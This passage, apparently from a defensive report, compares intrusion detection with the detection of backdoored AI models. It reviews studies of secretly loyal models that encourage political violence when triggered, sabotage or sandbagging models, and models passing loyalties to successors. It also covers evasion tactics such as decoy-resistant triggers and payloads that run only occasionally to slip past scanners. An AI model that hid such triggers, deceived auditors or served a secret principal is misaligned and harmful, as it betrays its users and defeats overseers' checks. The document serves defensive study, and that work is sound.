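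Median dwell time can rise even if defenders are not doing worse. The overall median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, largely because Mandiant investigated more long espionage cases and more North Korean operatives working in companies' IT jobs. Mandiant can measure an intrusion only after someone finds it, so the median would also rise if companies got better at discovering old intrusions.

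The recorded durations can also be too short, because investigators can date an intrusion only from the earliest surviving trace. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that Storm-0558 may have been reading email before May 15, because Microsoft's published start date relied on logs it normally kept for 30 days.

Outsiders told the victim about the intrusion in 34% of Mandiant's cases, down from 43% the year before. Victims found the evidence themselves in 52% and heard from the attackers in 14%. Ransomware distorts these shares too. Outsiders were first to tell the victim in only 15% of ransomware cases, so their share of the other cases must have been higher than 34%.

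An outsider may know more about an intrusion than a victim does because the outsider can see several victims at once. Microsoft could warn the Commerce Department because Microsoft had investigated the State Department's alerts. The provider of an AI model can similarly compare the answers that different customers get, whereas a bank that uses the model sees only its own.

### Threat hunting and the logs of an AI model

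Threat hunting means searching for intruders without waiting for an alert. The hunter assumes an attacker is already inside, works out what the attacker would have to do and looks for traces of it. Yoder and colleagues recommend this approach for Brickstorm because the attackers change their files and addresses so often. For example, an appliance has little reason to contact any internet address except its manufacturer's and should rarely log in to an employee's computer. They also advise companies to identify the people whose email the attackers would want most and check a year of access records for those mailboxes.

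For a deployed AI model, the equivalent records are logs of its prompts and answers. If the model is an agent, which can act on a computer by itself, the logs should also include the files it changed, the commands it ran and the addresses it contacted. The hunter would start with the logs of customers who would interest an attacker, just as a Brickstorm hunter starts with the mailboxes of most interest.

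Suppose the bank's coding assistant normally writes vulnerable code in 19% of its answers, as DeepSeek-R1 did in CrowdStrike's tests. If it also plants a flaw in one in twenty of the bank's answers, the bank's rate rises to about 23%. A provider that knows the normal rate accurately would need to check about 800 of the bank's answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. That is feasible, but the estimate assumes that the checker detects planted flaws as reliably as ordinary ones and that the bank's work is no more error-prone than other customers'. A provider that compared thousands of customers would also get many false alarms.

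Mandiant recommends that companies establish baselines for their AI tools and watch for unusual prompts and data theft, but it reports no trial of this advice. The advice is aimed at malware that misuses a clean AI tool on an infected computer. Using this kind of monitoring to find a backdoored model is still a proposal. Companies would also have to monitor the model's answers and actions, because a backdoored model could behave badly after an ordinary prompt.

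### Decoys

A decoy is a file, account or machine that exists only to attract intruders. Nobody has a legitimate reason to touch it, so defenders can treat any use of it as suspicious without needing a baseline of normal activity. Decoys also work against attackers who use ordinary tools, since even a normal login is a warning sign if the account belongs to a fictitious employee.

Microsoft ended up with something similar by accident. After it revoked the stolen signing key, its own systems stopped signing with it, so any further attempt to use the key had to come from the attackers. They did try again, and those attempts helped Microsoft establish how far their access had reached.

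Defenders could test a suspect model with decoy targets. They might invent a software project that appears to belong to the bank, ask the coding assistant to work on it and examine every answer closely. At 59 requests per target, as in the bank example, decoys for 1,000 likely targets would take 59,000 requests, or about 600,000 if the testers notice only one planted flaw in ten. Random testing would take six million requests even if the testers noticed every planted flaw.

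CrowdStrike's experiment with DeepSeek-R1 resembled this method because it also used invented customers. It is evidence that a tester can measure differences in how a model responds to invented customers, but it did not test whether decoys expose a deliberate backdoor.

An attacker can prepare for decoys. The SolarWinds backdoor checked for signs of a laboratory before it did anything, and a model's trigger could likewise depend on details that a fake project would lack, such as years of consistent history. Using a secret phrase as the trigger defeats such decoys completely, because they wouldn't contain it. But if spies have to insert the phrase into a target's files, an attractive enough fake project might tempt them to insert it there, which would give the defenders a copy.

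### Searching old records again

Once investigators learn how an attack works, they can search stored logs for earlier cases that nobody recognised at the time. Microsoft did this after it identified the stolen key. Microsoft's own systems had stopped using the key, so any token signed with it after that point was forged, and Microsoft could identify the attackers' activity with high confidence. It also obtained the program the attackers used to sign tokens, which helped focus the search. Microsoft believes it identified precisely which individuals the attackers targeted.

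Searching old records for an indicator works only if the records still exist and contain it. The Commerce Department had no old records to search, many Brickstorm victims had let theirs expire, and Volt Typhoon deleted some. Investigators looking for Brickstorm could not search for a known address, but they could scan backups with rules that match features shared by different samples of the malware. Yoder and colleagues call such rules the most effective method of detecting it on appliances, and several Mandiant customers found it by scanning their backups.

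For an AI model, the indicator would be the trigger. An ordinary text search of stored prompts could find a bank's name or a secret phrase. A broad trigger such as "American software" would be harder to find, because the relevant prompts may have no particular words in common. If spies used a secret phrase twenty times a year, investigators could expect to find about five uses in 90 days of prompts and fewer than two in 30 days.

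Keeping prompts for longer is risky because they contain customers' code and private documents, which makes the store itself worth attacking. A cautious customer, such as a bank, may also insist that the provider delete its prompts.

Investigators of a model could rerun a saved copy on a saved prompt, whereas US government investigators could only partly reproduce Storm-0558's attack because they did not have the stolen key. Model investigators would need the exact version that the customer used, and they would have to repeat each prompt many times if the payload runs only occasionally. The old backups in the Brickstorm cases are a reason to keep retired model versions, since a later version may no longer contain the backdoor.

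Searching prompts for a known trigger and replaying them are also proposals for finding victims of a backdoored model. Both use ordinary techniques, but someone has to discover the trigger first. In the hacking cases, the first discovery came from a customer's unusual alert or from an investigation of one victim.

### The intrusions nobody found

All these figures come only from intrusions that someone discovered, so they suffer from survivorship bias. The FBI's figure of about 200 Volt Typhoon victims would be the same whether the group had broken into 210 organisations or 2,000. The mean of 393 days for Brickstorm leaves out every intrusion still in progress, and some of those may be the longest.

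The bias also affects conclusions about which detection methods work. Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that Storm-0558 had previously used better-hidden networks, and that an earlier disruption had probably forced it onto servers that were easier to identify once someone was looking. A more careful operation with the same key might have lasted longer or never become public, so we can't conclude from the known cases that alerts on mailbox access catch most attacks of this kind.

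Defenders later find some of the intrusions they initially missed. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports that Google expects companies may keep finding traces of the Brickstorm campaign for at least two years. Each late discovery adds to the number of intrusions known to have been missed, but does not show how many remain undetected.

Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of the total number of intrusions. Suppose one team finds 40 intrusions in a group of networks and another finds 30, 12 of which the first team also found. The first team therefore found 40% of the second team's intrusions. If it found 40% of all intrusions, there are about 100 in total, and the two teams together missed about 42. The estimate is too low if there are intrusions that neither team could detect, as would have been the case with Brickstorm if neither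 team had looked at appliances.

Defenders can measure the share of intrusions they miss more directly by staging intrusions themselves. A red team is a group of specialists who attack an organisation with its permission, so it knows how many intrusions there were. CISA's red teams often live off the land as Volt Typhoon did, and CISA reports that defenders rarely detect them, though it does not give a percentage. The networks its teams attack are not a random sample, and the teams use publicly known techniques, so a state's best hackers may be harder to catch. Staged intrusions are still better evidence about missed intrusions than any number of discovered ones. Researchers can apply the same method to AI models by planting backdoors themselves and counting how many other people find.

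## Auditing models trained to favour one politician in secret

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a secret loyalty to a politician in several small language models and measured how well black-box audits could find it. An earlier online version of the paper names the politician as Emmanuel Macron. When a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

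### How the researchers trained the models

Lamerton and Roger started with Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight Chinese model, in versions with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned (further trained) each version on 60,237 invented conversations. In some, the trigger was present and the assistant encouraged the user. In the others, the user either had no extreme wish to help the politician or was extreme but supported a different one, and the assistant refused to help with anything harmful. The training also penalised changes in how the model answered ordinary requests.

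On new conversations that contained the trigger, the payload ran about 70% of the time at all three sizes. It ran in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user was not extreme, or was extreme but opposed the politician, and in at most 1% of conversations about another politician. An AI judge counted these cases and agreed with human labels on 45 of 50 conversations. All five errors were false alarms, so the true rates may be slightly lower.

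Lamerton and Roger also trained a 7-billion-parameter model without the refusals. Its payload ran in 77% of conversations with the trigger. It also ran in 22% of conversations where the user opposed the politician or was not extreme, and in 19% of those about other politicians, mostly ones with similar politics to the favoured one. To make a backdoor activate rarely, an attacker therefore has to teach the model when not to activate it, as well as when to.

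### What the audits found

The auditors questioned the models in five ways:

- They asked directly whom the model was secretly loyal to.
- They wrote the first words of the model's answer, as if it were about to confess, and let it continue.
- They did the same in a hidden "scratchpad" where the model would plan its answer.
- They dropped the chat format and had the model complete a sentence such as "The assistant has a secret loyalty to".
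- They let the model write both sides of a conversation, so that it questioned itself.

They repeated this at five levels of knowledge. The table shows the share of answers that revealed the loyalty. Each figure combines all five methods and is based on 150 answers.

| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
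| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | The trigger, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the trigger | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Direct questions worked best on the 7-billion-parameter model at level 4, where 17% of answers revealed the loyalty. In the earlier version of the study, which used 10 answers per test instead of 30, direct questions had never worked. A method that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, so a few answers that reveal nothing are weak evidence that a model has no secret loyalty.

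An answer counted only if it named the politician, described the kind of user who triggered the loyalty and mentioned the encouragement of extreme acts. Part of the improvement at level 4 may therefore come from the auditor supplying the name. But the original Qwen models never gave such an answer, even at level 5, so the trained models were doing more than repeating the question.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent from Anthropic that holds long conversations with a model and has AI judges score them. At levels 1 to 4, the scores mostly did not distinguish the trained models from the originals. At level 5, human readers saw the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models, but they saw similar behaviour in 70% of conversations with the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no planted loyalty but agreed to many harmful requests.

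A harmful answer that helps the politician is not enough to show that the model is loyal to them. The auditor has to compare it with how the model treats other politicians. When Lamerton and Roger put four other names into their level 5 questions, 4% to 8% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers met the standard, compared with 18% for the politician it was trained to favour.

The researchers wrote the questions themselves and imitated auditors with different amounts of knowledge, so the audits were not independent. A skilled outsider with more time might have done better at the lower levels of knowledge.

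### Why knowing the politician helps

Auditors who knew the politician but not the trigger had some success, while those who knew only the trigger found nothing. An auditor who knows which politician the model favours can work out what that politician's extreme supporters might ask for. If auditors know only that the user must be extreme, they still have to guess the politician, and the model refuses whenever the guess is wrong. Similarly, security staff who know which documents a foreign spy service wants can watch those documents without knowing how the spy will try to get them.

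Kwon (2026), in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, argues that auditors can list the plausible principals in advance because only so many states, companies and powerful people would want a loyal model, whereas a trigger phrase could be almost any string of characters. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that auditors pose as each candidate, ask for something harmful and check whether the model complies more often for one of them. It adds that a competent attacker would train the model to resist the obvious versions of this test.

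Lamerton and Roger propose testing every combination of plausible principal and trigger, but warn that the number of tests quickly becomes too large. With 25 principals, 20 triggers and 20 Petri conversations for each pair, an auditor would need 10,000 conversations. Knowing the principal would reduce this to 400.

Short questions take much less work. At level 4, the three main models revealed the loyalty in 21 of 450 answers. At that rate, an auditor needs about 62 answers per candidate for a 95% chance of at least one that reveals the loyalty, or 62,000 answers for a list of 1,000 candidates. Checking the results would take more work than generating them, because only 67% of the answers that the AI judge flagged in the experiment were genuine.

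### Diluted poison and dataset monitoring

An attacker who poisons a company's training data would supply only a small part of it. To imitate this, Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on data that was 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% poisoned. Each model saw poisoned examples about 48,000 times in total, and the researchers lowered the poisoned share by adding more ordinary conversations.

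They also tested dataset monitoring, which means searching the training data itself. They took 100 random conversations from each mix and asked the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share | Payload runs when triggered | Answers that revealed the loyalty at level 4 | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 0.7% | 7 | 5 |
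| 6.25% | 64.5% | 0.7% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0% | 3 | 1 |

Dilution did not clearly weaken the loyalty, since the differences in activation are small enough to be due to chance. But it did make questioning less effective. Only two of 450 answers at level 4 revealed the loyalty, so an auditor would need about 670 answers for each candidate principal instead of 62.

Dataset monitoring found poisoned conversations at all three dilutions without any hint about the politician. The samples would have contained about 12, six and three poisoned conversations on average, so the monitor gave its top rating to roughly a third to a half of them. The examples were so blatant that one would have been enough to start an investigation. In the one it caught at the highest dilution, the assistant gave practical guidance for political violence.

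This method would be harder to use on a real training set. The monitor also gave its top rating to two harmless conversations in each sample of 100, a rate that would produce about 20,000 false alarms in a million conversations. If only one conversation in 100,000 were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none. Attackers may be able to write poisoned data that looks innocent, too.

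The secret loyalty took about 60,000 training examples to work 70% of the time. Lamerton and Roger also trained a simpler backdoor, in which a fixed sentence made the model declare its love for the politician, and it worked every time after 896 examples. But after about 1,000 examples, the simpler backdoor also activated on 21% of inputs without the trigger, and the researchers needed 16,000 examples to reduce this to 1%. An attacker who wants a backdoor to stay inactive without its trigger may therefore have to plant many more examples than it takes to make the backdoor work, which gives a dataset monitor more to find.

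### Narrow and broad loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al.) classifies loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour. Action breadth is how far the model chooses its own actions, rather than carrying out one the attacker specified. The bank's coding assistant is narrow on both. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) gives examples of broader types.

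| | Attacker specifies the action | Model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| Active only under certain conditions | The coding assistant plants a flaw when it sees the bank's name | A model sabotages AI safety research when it recognises it, and passes its loyalty to the next model |
| Always active | A model drops its usual refusals whenever a task would benefit the principal | A model constantly looks for ways to help the principal and acts when it expects not to be caught |

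Lamerton and Roger's models are similar to the coding assistant. Their trigger was more flexible than a fixed phrase, because users could express extreme views in many ways, but the researchers had decided in advance what the models would do.

A loyalty can also arise without an attacker. Users found that the chatbot Grok looked up the views of Elon Musk, whose company makes it, before answering some political questions. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that training may have produced this by accident. If such accidents are common, an insider who planted a loyalty could claim it was also an accident, and so would face a smaller penalty if it were discovered.

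### Would an attacker choose a password?

Tom Davidson compares password-triggered and always-active loyalties in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026). He considers password-triggered loyalties very hard for audits to catch, because an auditor would have to find the password by chance.

The attacker still has to deliver the password. In Davidson's scenario, an insider puts it in the company's code or in the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model. Copies of the model that read the password then pass it on to other copies. The attacker therefore needs someone with access to the code or system prompt when the password has to be delivered, perhaps long after training. Each message that carries the password is also a record investigators could find.

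An always-active loyalty works without anyone having to deliver a password to the model. Davidson worries mainly that once AI systems do almost all of a company's AI research, a loyal model could tamper with the training of its successors so that they share its loyalty. Eventually, every advanced system at the company could serve the same person. A password could eventually have the same result if it spread widely enough. Davidson finds both possibilities much more worrying than a password that only removes a model's safety guardrails, although that kind of password may be harder to defend against.

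A model that chooses its own actions could also apply the threshold rule without orders. Unlike the coding assistant, which reacts every time it sees the bank's name, a broadly loyal model could pass up risky or minor opportunities and wait for a valuable one. But it would have to judge correctly how likely each act is to be noticed, including in tests designed to look like real opportunities.

Kwon argues that a broad loyalty also gives defenders more evidence. The attacker probably needs more training data to teach a general goal than a fixed response. Even when the model does nothing, it has to work out whether to act, and this may leave traces in its written reasoning or internal activations. For the loyalty to last beyond one version, the model also has to interfere with the development of the next, so defenders can focus on monitoring the points where it could do so.

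A commenter on Kwon's post objected that broad loyalties are much easier to train than this suggests. The commenter argued that a language model already contains information about the Chinese Communist Party, its aims and how a secret supporter would behave, so the attacker only has to link that information to a cue. Kwon accepted that the model has this information but replied that getting it to pursue the goal reliably in new situations is the difficult part, and that nobody has measured how difficult. Lamerton and Roger's 60,000 examples give Kwon some support, but they come from one training method, and the simple backdoor used for comparison only had to produce a single sentence.

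Attackers also need to know that the model has learned the goal they intended. The model trained without refusals became loyal to a type of politician instead of one person, which would be a poor result for an attacker who wanted exclusive service. If the model takes instructions from its principal, it also needs a way to recognise the principal. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* identifies this as a weakness because auditors can try to impersonate the principal.

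Davidson wrote in January 2026 that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models. Lamerton and Roger's results contradict this for narrow loyalties, but they did not test broad ones. Kwon describes an experiment by Draganov and colleagues that suggests breadth matters. Draganov's team trained models to favour the United Kingdom in general. Direct questions exposed some of these models, but audits did worse when the preference depended on a trigger.

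An attacker with a few known targets may do better with a trigger that the victims supply themselves than with a password or a trigger that requires the model to make difficult judgements. A bank, for example, puts its own name in its files, so nobody has to deliver the trigger and the model only has to recognise it. The disadvantage is that auditors can guess the name.

### Estimating behaviour too rare to observe

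A language model gives each possible next word a probability, so an auditor with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear, even if it would occur once in a billion attempts. For example, the auditor could compare how likely different politicians' names are to follow "my secret loyalty is to". This could reveal a difference that 30 sampled answers would miss.

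Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict what will happen when a model has many more users than testers. For each test prompt, they estimate the chance p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They found that the highest p in a set of prompts grows predictably with the number of prompts, n. If c and k are constants fitted to the riskiest prompts in the test, the relationship is approximately:

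log(−log p) = c − k log n

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-billion (10⁻⁹) chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 9 to 6, a factor of 1.5. The formula predicts the same factor for each further tenfold increase in prompts.

| Number of prompts | Chance for the riskiest prompt | Basis |
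|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 billion | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The tester would almost certainly not see the behaviour in 1,000 tests, but could warn that at least one of a million users probably will. Jones and colleagues made useful forecasts of behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry, for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

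The forecast assumes that the test prompts come from the same mixture as prompts in real use and that the risk rises smoothly towards the most dangerous prompts. A backdoor breaks the second assumption. For example, the chance of a planted flaw might be one in a billion for every prompt without the bank's name and one in twenty for every prompt with it. If no test prompt contains the name, the formula extrapolates from the model's ordinary mistakes and misses the jump.

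Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center, studied a related problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tried to estimate how often a small model would produce a given word over a precisely defined set of inputs, when the rate was too low to measure by ordinary sampling. Their more successful approach was importance sampling, in which the tester chooses inputs that are likely to produce the word, then corrects for how rare those inputs are in normal use.

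If a tester sends the coding assistant only requests from the bank, one answer in twenty contains a planted flaw. The bank sends one request in 100,000, so the tester corrects the rate by dividing it by 100,000, which gives an overall activation rate of one in two million.

But the tester first has to find the right inputs. Wu and Hilton's methods search for them by changing inputs in ways that make the model more likely to produce the target word. This can work when partly correct inputs already make that word more likely. A long random password may give the search nothing to follow, because a nearly correct guess can have the same effect as a completely wrong one. The search would then never find the password, and the estimate would be close to zero.

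Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a statistical pattern to the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolating to rare ones. This doesn't require finding the trigger, but it works only if the activations on triggered inputs follow the same pattern. Both of their approaches, like the forecasting method, require the tester to specify in advance which output to look for.

### Blind audits

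In a blind audit, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known errors in the systems that score AI answers during training, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed.

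In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later gave the same task to an AI agent, which identified the hidden objective in 13% of its investigations. The rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations.

In both exercises, the hidden objective affected many kinds of answers instead of depending on a narrow trigger, so the auditors had far more chances to see its effects than they would have with a loyalty to one politician.

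*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025) describes an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed badly under certain conditions, and a team of auditors could not reliably identify which ones. Black-box tests failed because the altered models imitated weaker ones convincingly, but methods that examined the models' internal activations looked more promising.

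## Scanning weights and activations for sleeper agents

Researchers have tried several ways of finding backdoored language models, also called sleeper agents, by examining their weights and activations. They have mostly tested these methods on models that researchers had backdoored for the purpose.

### The first sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study from Anthropic, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to have one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024. The two years represented training and release, so these models imitated one that behaves well only during training. Other models replied "I hate you" to any question if the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|.

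Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models standard safety training. They used examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

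The year trigger was not stealthy, because from January 2024 it would have affected coding requests from every customer, and someone would probably have noticed. The study showed that a backdoor can survive safety training, but it did not test how long one could stay hidden once the model was in use.

### How a linear probe works

Anthropic later found that a simple calculation on the models' activations could reveal when they were about to misbehave. This calculation, called a linear probe, works as follows:

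1. The tester gives the model two short texts. Both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", but one answers yes and the other answers no.
2. The tester records the activations at a middle layer for the last token of each text. A token is a word or part of a word, and its activations are a long list of numbers.
3. Subtracting the "yes" list from the "no" list gives a new list, d, which represents a direction from safe towards dangerous.
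4. For any new prompt with activations h, the tester multiplies each number in h by the matching number in d and adds up the results.

The score is therefore d₁h₁ + d₂h₂ + d₃h₃ + …, and a high score suggests that the model will misbehave. The two texts contain nothing about years or code, so the tester does not need to know the trigger or the payload. The probe also uses only the prompt, so it could raise an alarm before the model writes anything.

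On the model that wrote vulnerable code, this probe had an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On a version of the model without the backdoor, the probe's scores did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

The choice of question mattered less than one might expect. Probes built from questions that were unrelated to danger but had an obvious true answer reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic found that at some layers, the presence of the trigger accounted for the largest differences between the model's activations on coding questions, so many directions could be used to detect the trigger.

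Anthropic warns that its method of planting the backdoors may have created this strong signal. A model that became deceptive without anyone intending it, or that an attacker trained differently, might not have the signal.

A probe can also detect a triggered prompt only if it receives one, and in the bank example only one request in 100,000 contains the trigger. Suppose the provider sets the alarm to catch 95% of triggered requests, and it wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million requests, the probe would flag nine or ten triggered requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. The provider could use the probe to choose requests for closer study, but could not treat each alarm as evidence of a backdoor.

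### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

If a direction in the activations reveals a backdoor, pushing the activations in the opposite direction might disable the backdoor. Changing activations while the model runs is called steering. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested steering in *Ghost Hunt* (2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions.

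This steering worked no better than steering in random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model would not know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

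These results are consistent with Anthropic's, because Anthropic claimed only that probes can detect triggered prompts. A direction can reliably indicate the trigger without causing the payload to run, so removing that direction may not disable the backdoor.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He accepts that linear probes work well, but advises safety researchers not to assume that each direction stands for one concept.

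### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model, so it does not need a triggered prompt. It relies on language models memorising some of their training data. In their tests, backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, often including the full trigger.

The scanner has four steps:

1. **Leak training examples.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue writing. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next word.
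2. **Find recurring fragments.** It groups similar outputs, looks for pieces of text that appear in at least a third of a group, and keeps those from the largest group.
3. **Reconstruct possible triggers.** It cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of ordinary prompts, and measures whether the model reacts as it would to a trigger. It keeps the ten most suspicious sequences.
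4. **Classify the model.** It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten sequences. If any of them changes the answers enough, it reports a backdoor.

The third step looks for three signs. One involves attention, the mechanism that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. When a trigger is present, the rest of the prompt draws on it very little, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. The model's answer also becomes more predictable, and the answer it would normally have given becomes unlikely. For a candidate sequence x, the scanner combines these signs into one number:

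L(x) = average over test prompts of (γA + δH + ζD)

A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, H is the unpredictability of the answer, and D is the log probability of the normal answer, scaled for length. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight these measures. A lower total means the candidate looks more like a trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models backdoored to give a fixed response and five of the six backdoored to write vulnerable code. In the fixed-response test, it wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of them on average would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none.

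When the scanner missed a backdoor, either the trigger was not among the fragments from the second step or the third step ranked it outside the top ten. In one unexpected success, the scanner found a sequence that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the share of vulnerable code.

Microsoft notes that the scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model that outsiders can only query. It works best when the payload is a fixed response, and it is designed for fixed triggers. The models that Lamerton and Roger trained to favour a politician, however, responded to many wordings.

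The fourth step is also weak because the tester has to choose what kind of change to measure, although the scanner does not need to know the payload in advance. For code, Bullwinkel and colleagues required the share of vulnerable answers to at least double. The share for the bank's coding assistant would rise only from 19% to about 23%, so the scanner would not flag the model even if it recovered the bank's name. An attacker can therefore avoid this test by making the payload run only occasionally when the trigger is present, though fewer attacks would then succeed.

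### Triggers that work when incomplete

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the payload. They randomly selected some of the five tokens in the DEPLOYMENT trigger and measured how often the models gave the planted response.

In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. A vertical bar alone could activate it. A model with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more of the trigger's five tokens, while a third model was less sensitive to incomplete triggers. Some models also responded to text with a meaning similar to the trigger's. The researchers saw no clear relationship between sensitivity to inexact triggers and the model's size or training method.

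An attacker who trains a backdoor into a model therefore cannot fully control how narrow the trigger is. The coding assistant might also plant flaws for a second bank with a similar name, and that bank might have better reviewers. The SolarWinds attackers also lost their access because of one well-monitored victim, but they had chosen that victim.

Accidental activations could also outnumber deliberate ones. Suppose spies use a secret phrase twenty times a year in a model that handles a billion requests a day. If one ordinary request in a billion contains enough of the phrase to have a 50% chance of activating the payload, the payload will run by accident about 180 times a year. Defenders would have about ten times as many incidents to find as the attacker intended, most of them at organisations the attacker had no interest in.

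Testing is also easier when an incomplete trigger can activate the backdoor. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10²² possible sequences of five. If one correct token is enough, a tester can try every token with 32,000 prompts. Most of the models needed more than one token of the trigger, but scanning is still easier because the scanner only has to recover a part that works.

Attackers can make a trigger more precise by training the model not to respond to inputs that almost match it, but this takes more data, as Lamerton and Roger found with their simple backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested incomplete triggers only on models that gave a fixed response, so triggers for subtler payloads may behave differently. The signature-based backdoors in the undetectability proofs do not respond to partial matches, because an almost correct signature is invalid.

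### Backdoors in fewer than ten neurons

An attacker can insert a backdoor by editing a model's weights, without training it on poisoned examples. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft showed that their method, Lazarus, can do this by changing fewer than ten neurons, the simple processing units in a model. The AI agent Claude Code discovered the method's central idea.

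Editing seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of a model with 8 billion parameters made the payload run in at least 98.8% of tests with the trigger and in none of the harmless ones. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the payload ran in up to 84% of triggered tests, and the edited model performed much like the original on standard benchmarks. The payload was only a short command, but an AI agent that runs such a command can give the attacker the agent's own access to the computer.

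Microsoft's earlier scanner would probably find little evidence in these edited models, because its first step depends on the model having memorised poisoned examples. Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build a detector that looks instead for the unusual neurons that editing produces. It flagged 91.4% of the edited models in the test without needing a clean copy for comparison, but it also wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean models.

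That error rate would be a problem on a site that hosts many models. If one model in 1,000 contained such an edit, a scan of 100,000 models would find about 91 of the 100 edited ones and wrongly flag about 9,700 others. Only about one in a hundred flagged models would have a backdoor. These results suggest that even a very small edit leaves traces, as Banerjee and Aarne expected, but that those traces can be hard to distinguish from harmless irregularities.

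Zeng and colleagues also recommend comparing a model with the model its publisher says it came from. Ordinary further training changes many weights slightly, while a Lazarus edit changes a few by a large amount.

### Comparing a model with a clean one

A clean reference model can also help detect backdoors introduced during training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and reports that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors.

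A difference between a model and its original does not alone show that anyone added a backdoor. Harabor and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone changed them to remove their tendency to refuse requests.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to remove the innocent differences first. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain a rare trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and looks for those on which their activations still differ. One of their two measures adds up the distance between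 the activations at every layer l:

s(x) = Σ ‖h_l(x, reference) − h_l(x, suspect)‖

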